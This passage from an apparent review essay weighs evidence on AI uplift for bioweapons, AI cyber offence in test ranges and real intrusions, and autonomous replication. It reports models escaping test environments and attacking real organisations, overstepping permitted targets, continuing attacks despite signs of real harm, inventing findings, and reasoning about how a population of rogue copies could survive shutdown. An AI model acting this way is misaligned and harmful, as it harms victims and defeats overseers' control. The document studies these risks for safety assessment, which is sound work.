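This weakens the case that tacit knowledge is the only barrier, but it is still a barrier, since most of the 29 people who chose the right materials failed. Those 29 may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right materials. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished this task, which is roughly twice as many as did but still a minority.

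Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They rank these skills by how long they take to learn, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. Manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Recognising common failures takes weeks to months, adjusting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need mainly the easier skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have from school or work.

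The Active Site trial supports part of this. More than half of the internet group mastered the task that was supposed to need a mentor, without a mentor or AI. But fewer than one in fifteen completed all three core tasks, so competence at single skills isn't enough to finish a whole piece of work. Jia and colleagues' point about how many people have learned these skills is also weaker evidence about lone novices than it looks, since most students have teachers to correct them.

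Brent and McKelvey (2025) took the most alarmed position in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. If "motivated users" means novices, the trial is evidence against their claim, at least for models from mid-2025. It provides much less evidence about users who start with some training.

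### Newer models

AI companies released four leading models while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR, and many more have come out since. Rodriguez and colleagues find that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. Newer models also handle badly worded questions much better, which matters because novices often don't know what to ask. Both findings suggest that a repeat of the trial would show more uplift, but they concern the quality of the advice. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

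Newer models still show weaknesses on tests that resemble laboratory work more closely than an exam does. *LABBench2* (2026) made an older set of biology questions more realistic, for instance by asking for written answers and making the model find the relevant files. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks with raw data, because tests built from published figures may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that real work involves.

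In a separate test, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), the start-up Gamow Labs examined AI agents' judgement. For each of 20 decisions taken from real laboratory records, the agents received the evidence the scientists had at the time and had to say what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge but had not seen what mattered. The test is small and each agent tried each task only once, but it covers the kind of judgement that a novice would most need from AI.

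### Novices or experts

Some researchers think that novices are the wrong people to study. A novice needs help with almost everything, while a trained biologist may need it with only one or two parts of a harmful project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five parts and AI raises the chance of managing a difficult part from 20% to 50%. A novice finds all five parts difficult, so AI raises their chance of completing the project from 0.03% to about 3%. An expert who finds only one part difficult, and has a 90% chance at each of the others, sees their chance rise from 13% to 33%. The novice's chance grows about a hundredfold and the expert's only two and a half times, but with AI the expert is still about ten times as likely as the novice to complete the project.

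Experts are also better able to use the advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can recognise a wrong answer and think of the right follow-up question, while novices may not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may depend on what the user already knows and may be much greater for digital than for physical work.

The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. A small chance of success for each of millions of novices could matter more than a large chance for each of a few thousand experts, most of whom have careers to lose and colleagues who would notice an attempt.

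The few trials with experts have measured written plans and answers. In early 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, with and without GPT-4. AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The same year, RAND found no significant effect of AI on the quality of attack plans. But in 2026, Anthropic reported a significant effect in a trial connected with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable.

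No comparable trial of experts in a physical laboratory seems to be public. METR says this is partly because experts are harder to recruit, success at original work is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and research with possible harmful uses needs stricter oversight. Evidence from ordinary science is only suggestive. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

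### What a useful adviser needs

How much AI helps seems to depend on how accurate and practical its advice is, and on whether a person can carry it out. The knowledge that matters is mainly working knowledge of the field, and recall of obscure facts is a poor guide to how useful a model will be. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone averaged 10.7% on HLE, and the best scored 21.1%. On the test about human pathogens, the models averaged 41.1%, ten percentage points above the experts. A model can therefore get most of HLE wrong and still give better practical answers than a specialist.

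The evidence that puzzle-solving isn't required is weaker. Models that did badly on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 helped novices outscore experts on written tests, so answering practical questions can't require much of that skill. But in the laboratory trial, the same models failed to work out which materials fitted together, which is a small puzzle. Unlike an ARC task, this puzzle has well-known rules, and ordinary software can help solve it. Even so, the models that now get it right are also much better at ARC-AGI, and the trial can't separate the two improvements.

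Active Site also measured participants' nonverbal reasoning, which psychologists usually test with wordless puzzles. Only one task had enough successes to analyse. In the internet group, people with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at it. The pattern in the AI group was almost as strong, though not statistically significant by itself, and a direct comparison found no difference in the pattern between the groups. Skill at puzzles may well help someone who is learning laboratory work, but in this threat model a human can supply that skill, so the AI doesn't have to.

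Solving the ARC-AGI puzzles also doesn't make a model a good adviser. GPT-6 Astra almost fully solved ARC-AGI-3 in its best setup but met only two-fifths of the criteria for choosing the next experiment. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the puzzles. Two experts in pandemic science then tested whether a version without safeguards could come up with new biological threats from open-ended requests. They found it weak at combining known ideas into anything creative or novel, according to the system card as quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). A threat that depended on real invention would demand more of the AI than the trials have tested, as Chollet's theory suggests.

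Before the Active Site trial began, o3 had beaten most virologists at troubleshooting, and participants could use it. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the practical-advice explanation. Good answers to an expert's well-phrased questions were evidently not enough. The advice also has to be right when a beginner asks a vague question that leaves out the important detail, and the beginner has to be able to act on it.

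If a repeat with 2026 models found a large effect, it would fit this explanation, but it would also fit the view that novices gain little until models become good at unfamiliar puzzles. Researchers could tell the two apart by adding a third group that used a 2025 model, with experts correcting the model's answers before participants saw them. If that group did as well as the one with the newest model, accurate advice would be enough. If it did no better than the group with only the internet, the barrier would be the hands-on work, which better advice alone would not remove.

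## Cyber offence in test ranges and real intrusions

An AI can carry out a whole hack itself because every step happens on computers, whereas an AI that advises on biology needs a person to do the laboratory work. An AI that hacks also usually finds out at once whether a step has worked, which makes hacking much easier to practise.

### How practice builds the skill

Hacking meets both of ARC Prize's conditions for automating work, which are enough knowledge and exact feedback. Security specialists have long trained on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice machine and retrieves a hidden text, the flag. A program can check the text, so no expert has to grade the attempt.

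Practice material is plentiful because companies and researchers publish records of software flaws. ExploitGym, a test that Anthropic used in July 2026 to assess Claude Opus 5, contains 869 real flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists 1,507 in another test, CyberGym. Developers could turn the same public records into training exercises.

Attempts are also cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a challenge that would take a human expert about 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved it in under 11 minutes for $1.73, according to the software company MindStudio. At such prices, a developer can have a model attempt thousands of exercises, reward the attempts that find the flag, and repeat the process.

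Automatic checks have gaps. In ExploitGym, models sometimes reach the flag through a flaw other than the intended one, so an AI judge reviews each success. Such gaps matter for scoring a test but hardly at all for training, because a model that exploits an unintended flaw still gets practice at breaking in.

It is unclear how much developers train models specifically for hacking. Anthropic wrote that any hacking skill in its model Claude Sonnet 5 "likely emerges from its general capabilities", not from targeted training. Much of that skill may therefore come from practice at ordinary programming. But "general capabilities" could also include the skills a model uses on unfamiliar puzzles, so one has to look at what the models did.

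### Simulated company networks

AISI's most demanding tests are its "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a complete attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and an objective, and has to work out how to reach that objective without help. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

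Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the range within weeks of Mythos Preview. The table shows how many times each model completed the range in ten attempts.

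| Model | AISI result from 2026 | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April, then May | 2, then 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July | 8 | 0 |

Small gains in reliability per step greatly increase the chance of completing all 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would need about 96% reliability per step to complete three attempts in ten, and about 99.3% to complete eight in ten. But models can retry, and AISI found that their results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

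The models achieved these results mainly by recombining known methods. According to AISI, the ranges contain weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Any trained specialist would recognise each of them. The layout of the network and the order in which the weaknesses have to be used are new to the model.

If Chollet's theory is right, a poor learner should stall when a plan involves several unfamiliar situations. Opus 5 finished 80% of its attempts, so either the range contained few such situations or the model handled nearly all of them. The failures don't fit the theory any better. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections, so the unfamiliar industrial equipment wasn't what stopped it.

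AISI also tests individual skills with a suite of shorter tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures task length by how long an expert would take, and finds the length that a model completes 80% of the time with a small token budget. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then beat that trend by completing all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. With only six such tasks, AISI can't say how much further the model's ability extends.

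### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To use a new software flaw, an attacker has to find it and then build an exploit, a reliable way to turn the flaw into unauthorised access or control. Anthropic said Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations, was a leap forward in both. Epoch AI compared that claim with the public evidence and found good support for only one of the two advances.

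Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into a single score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI attributed sceptics' claim that the two models were equally good partly to results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

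The jump was less even than it looks from a single score. In one test, Anthropic gave models a collection of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a full exploit. Mythos Preview relied heavily on two especially useful flaws. Without them, its success rate fell to 4.4% of attempts, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's own report. With all the flaws available, its successor, Mythos 5, produced a full exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5 and 22 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran the test without some of the browser's normal protections, so none of these exploits could have taken over an ordinary user's computer on its own.

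Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May, as some of them began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

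The code library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model on par with elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious one.

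Finding a flaw in a large program is somewhat like playing ARC-AGI-3, because every large program is unfamiliar and the model has to work out rules it has never seen. But in these cases the model could usually read the program's source code, which sets out the rules in a language the model knows. An ARC-AGI-3 player gets no such text.

### Break-ins to real systems

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A handful of intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so the hackers had to check them.

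The hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. The security blog mbgsec (2025) describes a real gain in the ability to coordinate such tools, but calls the operation noisy and criticises Anthropic for publishing no technical data that would let others investigate. Even by Anthropic's account, nothing in the campaign required working out an unfamiliar rule. People also supplied the judgement that Claude lacked, as one would expect when a human attacker uses an AI.

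In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations without a human attacker. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 records of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. In August it found a fourth, in records that the search had missed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

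Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which models used "basic techniques" and no complex flaws. When one of the models, Opus 4.7, couldn't reach its fictional target, it found a real company with the same name and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. So a model that scored under 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 could break into a real, poorly protected system by itself.

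Mythos 5 had to improvise more. It planned to publish a malicious package in a public software repository but did not meet the requirements for an account. After several failed attempts it got around the requirements, and 15 real systems installed the package before the repository removed it. This took persistence and planning over a long run, though each obstacle was the kind people meet when they register for a website.

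OpenAI's case comes closest to a new discovery, because its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Such a flaw can still be a familiar type of mistake in a new place, as Mozilla found in its own software.

All the Claude models involved in the three incidents misunderstood their situation, or at least wrote as if they did. An internal research model spent much of its run testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In ARC-AGI-3, false theories like these usually end the game. Here they didn't stop the attacks, because an attacker can exploit a weak password without knowing that the company is real. Poor understanding made the models more dangerous, since the research model stopped once it realised that its target was real.

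In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier view that the models had been mistaken and concluded that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI saw related behaviour in a July test. OpenAI reports that AISI found 19 cases of models going beyond their permitted targets, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, AISI said the attempts had failed. It also warned that its test design had encouraged them, so the attempts are better evidence about the models' restraint than about their skill.

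### Records without a new idea

Two mathematical records from September 2026 show how far AI can get by improving known methods. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger one, such as 3 and 5 for 15. No ordinary computer can do this in a reasonable time for a number with several hundred digits. Researchers track progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers.

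The factoring record had stood at 829 bits, or 250 digits, since February 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude's help. Weis ran the calculation on idle graphics chips, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on them, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The job took ten days and about 30 years of chip time, equivalent to roughly 1,100 chips running at once.

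Neither record needed a new mathematical idea. The standard formula for the best known factoring method gives a rough idea of how much that matters:

| Size of number | Work, compared with the 896-bit record |
|---|---|
| 829 bits (the 2020 record) | about one-seventh |
| 896 bits | 1 |
| 1,024 bits (older keys) | about 30 times |
| 2,048 bits (common today) | more than 10 billion times |

Better software and more chips closed the sevenfold gap between the old record and the new one. They could plausibly close the next gap too, since 30 times the work is about 900 years of chip time, which a large data centre could finish in weeks. But tuning won't close the ten-billion-fold gap to a 2,048-bit key. Breaking one would take a new idea or a different kind of machine, such as a large quantum computer.

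AI has begun to produce new ideas in cryptography as well. In July, Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and used it to recover the secret key, according to TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours*. Nobody had pointed out this symmetry before, so finding it is the closest example in the cyber evidence to the abstraction that novel puzzles require. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, the company's agents and human cryptographers found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper.

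These discoveries have so far had little practical effect on security. Anthropic says the HAWK result threatens no system in use, and the DeepMind work leaves 2,048-bit keys secure. Another Anthropic result, at the end of November, alarmed many people, but *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes cryptographers who regard it as important but theoretical. The break-ins that reached real data used known methods and did not involve breaking encryption.

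### Where hacking resembles ARC-AGI-3

The case for linking puzzles to hacking is stronger for ARC-AGI-3 than for the earlier versions. The coloured-grid puzzles in those versions show the solver everything relevant at the start, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that an AI can therefore solve them without exploring. An intruder in an unfamiliar network starts with almost no information and has to act to get more, as a player does in ARC-AGI-3.

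The *ARC-AGI-3* paper divides what its games test into four abilities. AISI's ranges call for some of them more than others.

| Ability | In an ARC-AGI-3 game | In an AISI range |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The player learns the game by acting | The model has to discover the network by acting |
| Modelling | The rules are new | The layout is new, but the software is mostly familiar |
| Goal-setting | Nobody states the goal | AISI states the goal |
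| Planning | The player works out a route to the goal | The model links dozens of steps |

The overlap is therefore large for exploration and planning, partial for modelling, and missing for goal-setting. In a real attack, too, a human criminal would usually choose the goal. An AI acting alone would have to choose its own goal, so its task would be closer to the games.

Some evidence supports the connection between hacking and reasoning. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested ten AI agents on ten hacking challenges and found that using more tokens did not reliably improve results. It concluded that success depended more on the quality of reasoning and the choice of actions than on the number of attempts. If hacking only required trying every known method in turn, the agents that tried the most should have done best.

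The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI models from before and after the big improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on long, multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Astra also found a new flaw in an up-to-date phone by working out how parts of the phone's software behaved. This is much more like playing an unexplained game than reading source code is.

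Both improvements could come from better training in general. One of Irregular's results also fits poorly with the idea that a single skill explains both. On short tasks about avoiding detection, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%, so whatever made Astra so much better at unfamiliar games did not help there, though tasks that short may leave little to explore.

GPT-5.5 is a more direct counterexample. It completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in two of its first ten attempts but scored under 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. That score probably understates its skill at the games because of the official harness. But anyone who used the published score to rule out a complete attack on a small network would have been wrong.

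### Defended networks

AISI's two original ranges record suspicious activity, but no active defenders respond to it, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests therefore leave out dealing with defenders' responses, the part of a real attack where an inefficient learner should do worst according to Chollet's theory.

AISI's newer range, Doing Life, adds basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. By July 2026 no model had completed it, although Opus 5 had reached step 22 of 23. It still has no human team that changes the network during an attack. Irregular's long scenarios come closer to real conditions, because their monitoring responds to the attacker and their simulated employees vary in how careful they are. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios.

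Astra's results on real products were more mixed. Irregular gave it 226 challenges involving current software and hardware with no planted flaws. It solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nevertheless placed Astra at the "Critical" level of its safety policy. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws across multiple well-protected systems without a person directing each step. The two assessments are compatible if "well-protected" covers many systems that are not fully hardened.

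In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a comment from the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the security basics of the past thirty years still decide the outcome of an attack. The Claude incidents support this, since stronger passwords and similar measures would have blocked much of what the models did. But many organisations neglect these basics and remain exposed. Two of the three victims in Anthropic's first report did not notice the intrusion until Anthropic told them, so they could not adapt to it.

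## Tests of the steps in autonomous replication

Unlike a hacker, who can stop after taking what they came for, an AI that replicates on its own has to keep operating to survive. METR, then called ARC Evals, set out this threat in 2023 in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues), which calls the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and divides it into four parts. The AI has to make money; turn money or other resources into computing power; install itself on new machines and improve itself; and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

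The first three parts are jobs that an engineer or a criminal might do. The fourth, a general ability to cope with surprises, is the closest to what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

The definition does not require the AI to escape from its developer, because someone might leak or steal the model's weights. The worry is what an AI could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, such as training better successors or paying people to commit crimes. METR has since described this as the "rogue replication" threat model. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thinks authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of such AIs. Even so, METR gave low priority to a special threshold for replication and preferred to test adaptation and general autonomy.

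One possible reason for that choice is that the harm depends on what the copies do, and governments and chip makers could keep rogue copies from using most of the world's AI chips.

### Twelve tasks in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four AI agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. They chose tasks easier than replication, so an AI that could replicate should have passed most or all of them. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and harder ones included setting up a small language model on a rented server.

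The agents succeeded in 9 of their 48 attempts, all on the four easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, then got stuck at the first serious difficulty. One agent kept trying the same thing until the end in more than half of its failed tasks. Another agent had to make the program it ran on always restart after a crash. While testing its solution, it wrote a command that would have shut that program down.

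These failures closely resemble those ARC Prize later found in the games. Agents blamed the wrong cause for an error and kept acting on that belief. The failures may also partly share a cause, because at least one agent's harness deleted the earliest actions from its history once it grew too long, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did. Kinniment and colleagues warned that better harnesses or further training could quickly improve such agents, and that their results could not rule out replication by the next generation of models.

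### RepliBench

AISI developed the same approach into RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations released in 2025. The evaluations cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, copying the model onto new computers, and keeping it running there. Some test whether a model can pass the identity checks that financial services require, or buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI runs them in a closed environment and simulates outside services where it can.

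AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives scores for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and to keep their access. AISI does not appear to have published a newer figure on the same measure.

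AISI says that a model unable to do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but that a model able to do them all might still fail. The first claim depends on which tasks are necessary. A model that anyone can download doesn't need to steal its own weights, and a person who wanted it to replicate could open the accounts and pay the first bills, so the model's inability to pass an identity check wouldn't prevent replication.

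An average score is also a poor guide to whether a model can complete the whole path. A model that averages 60% over ten steps might do six of them perfectly and always fail the other four, and so never complete the path. If it instead succeeds 60% of the time at every step, it completes all ten about 0.6% of the time.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose replication takes ten steps, an AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the attempt. The AI then completes all ten about 35% of the time. If its error rate were halved, so that it succeeded at 95% of steps, this would rise to about 60%. If it could instead retry each failed step once, again with a 90% chance of success, it would get past 99% of steps and complete all ten about 90% of the time.

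That assumes the second try is a fresh chance, which it wasn't for the 2023 agents that repeated the same failed command. What matters is how often an AI recovers after a failure:

**Chance of getting past a step = first-try success + (first-try failure × chance of recovery)**

The table applies this to ten steps, again with invented numbers.

| Success at first try | Recovery after a failure | Completes all ten steps |
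|---|---|---|
| 90% | Never | 35% |
| 95% | Never | 60% |
| 90% | Half the time | 60% |
| 80% | Nine times in ten | 82% |

The AI in the last row makes four times as many mistakes as the one in the second row, yet it is much more likely to finish. Recovering from unexpected failures may therefore matter more than peak skill, and tests that score each step alone can miss this ability.

Recovery matters even more for survival, because survival has no final step. A copy with a 99% chance of surviving each day has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. If it could recover from 90% of the events that would otherwise end it, that chance would rise to about 69%. But it could not recover from some failures, such as an owner wiping the machine.

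A population of AI copies can survive even if most copies leave no successor. Suppose seven copies in ten disappear without a successor and the other three leave five each. The average is 1.5 successors per copy, so the population tends to grow. A single copy's line would still die out about 80% of the time, but if ten copies each started a line, all ten lines would die out only about 10% of the time. As with repeated attempts at one plan, the 10% figure holds only if the copies fail for unrelated reasons.

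### New problems or ordinary administration

By this arithmetic, autonomous replication may depend more on learning on the spot than the other three threats do, because a rogue copy has no human partner to correct it. Over months it would probably meet failures that neither its training nor its notes covered, and a copy that learned poorly would get stuck on one of them.

The opposing view is that nearly every step is ordinary computer administration. Engineers rent servers, install software and restart crashed programs every day, and models are trained on the manuals and forum posts that engineers have written about common errors. Unlike ARC-AGI-3 games, computers also often display a message about what went wrong. Kinniment and colleagues noted that even the 2023 agents recovered from some mistakes, especially when an error message was informative.

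Several experiments support this view, at least for copying. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process instead of scoring separate tasks. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that the copying succeeded. A forum essay on the Fudan work, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, notes that fairly weak models copied their weights and harness and changed their approach after errors, but did not meet METR's full definition.

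In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an even smaller model could carry out part of the replication process. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. The largest models may have more than 500 times as many parameters. Zhou and Freeman say that such an AI, unlike ordinary malicious software, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices on its own. This is weaker evidence of abstraction on novel puzzles than it sounds, because a device that is unfamiliar to a model can still follow rules the model knows from other computers.

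The same research shows how a population of models could get by with less learning, because once one copy solves a problem, the rest can read its answer. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes would stop helping if somebody changed the devices in a way that made the advice wrong.

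The evidence supports the ordinary-administration view well for installing a copy, but much less for keeping it running, where the models in AISI's tests did badly. They could have done badly because persistence calls for new ideas, or because long tasks give even routine errors more chances to end an attempt. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing models on pairs of equally long tasks, one containing well-documented faults and the other a fault that no manual describes. If models did equally well on both, length would be the main obstacle. No such comparison seems to be public.

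### Complete chains in simplified tests

In 2026 researchers began to show AI systems completing every step in a row: breaking into a computer, copying themselves to it and starting again from there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes an experiment by the security laboratory Palisade Research in which each working copy then attacked more computers. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 467* that a team from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions built a prototype that runs its AI model on the computers it has taken over.

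Anthropic's researchers placed an AI program on one of eight simulated devices and told it to spread to the others. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them, as one would expect, since each added step is another chance to fail. Zhou and Freeman estimated that these models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

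The test was easy in an important respect because the researchers had left the devices accessible without a password. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the researchers call their results an upper bound and say "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Nolan quotes stronger objections from Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system. Kurtzer complained that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the experiment still "failed to demonstrate the headline".

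Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not show an AI spreading across real household devices. The lack of a break-in matters less than he implies, because Palisade's agents did break into their targets and other models have entered real systems during tests. But nobody has shown one AI doing all of this and then covering its own costs and staying hidden.

Hardware is also an obstacle. Watkins, a security expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, says a model as powerful as Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention.

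A small model avoids that problem but may be extremely slow. Anthropic's researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed it would need about eight years to generate 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set in its simulated company network, although models can usually process input faster than they generate output. For now, an AI that fits on cheap devices is likely to be too weak or too slow to handle much trouble, while one capable enough is hard to move and hide. Better small models would ease the first problem, but larger models would still be hard to move and hide.

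### Survival against people

None of these results shows that an AI could survive attempts to shut it down. AISI noted that outside of tests, an AI would have to complete several steps in sequence without being detected, and judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed at this. Security staff would also learn from each copy they found, and Chollet's theory predicts that an inefficient learner would fail in that situation.

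A developer could not switch off a widely spread population of AI copies from one place. The population could also divide into separate groups with different habits, so that finding one group would not expose the rest. Police and intelligence agencies have found some human hacker networks very hard to eliminate for similar reasons. However, copies of a single model would share weaknesses, which would make it hard to keep the groups different.

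Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days and never ran out of vulnerable devices, it would grow from one to a million in about two months. Defenders could study it and publish a fix well before then, but many owners of cheap television boxes might never install the fix.

### Ability and inclination

All of these tests, including Palisade's, measure whether an AI can replicate when people ask it to, not whether it is inclined to. Kinniment and colleagues even edited out refusals. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, a supervisor replaced the sentence with one in which the agent agreed to make a plan.

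AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Models have since gone beyond their instructions in other ways. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that agents in one of its own hacking tests took "sustained action against real people" outside their task. In such incidents, models overreach while pursuing an assigned task, which is different from trying to keep themselves running.

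In early 2026, METR judged that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

The inclination to spread could also come from a person who tells an open-weight model to do so. One instruction would be enough, because each copy could pass it on to the next.

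## Measurements of AI research automation

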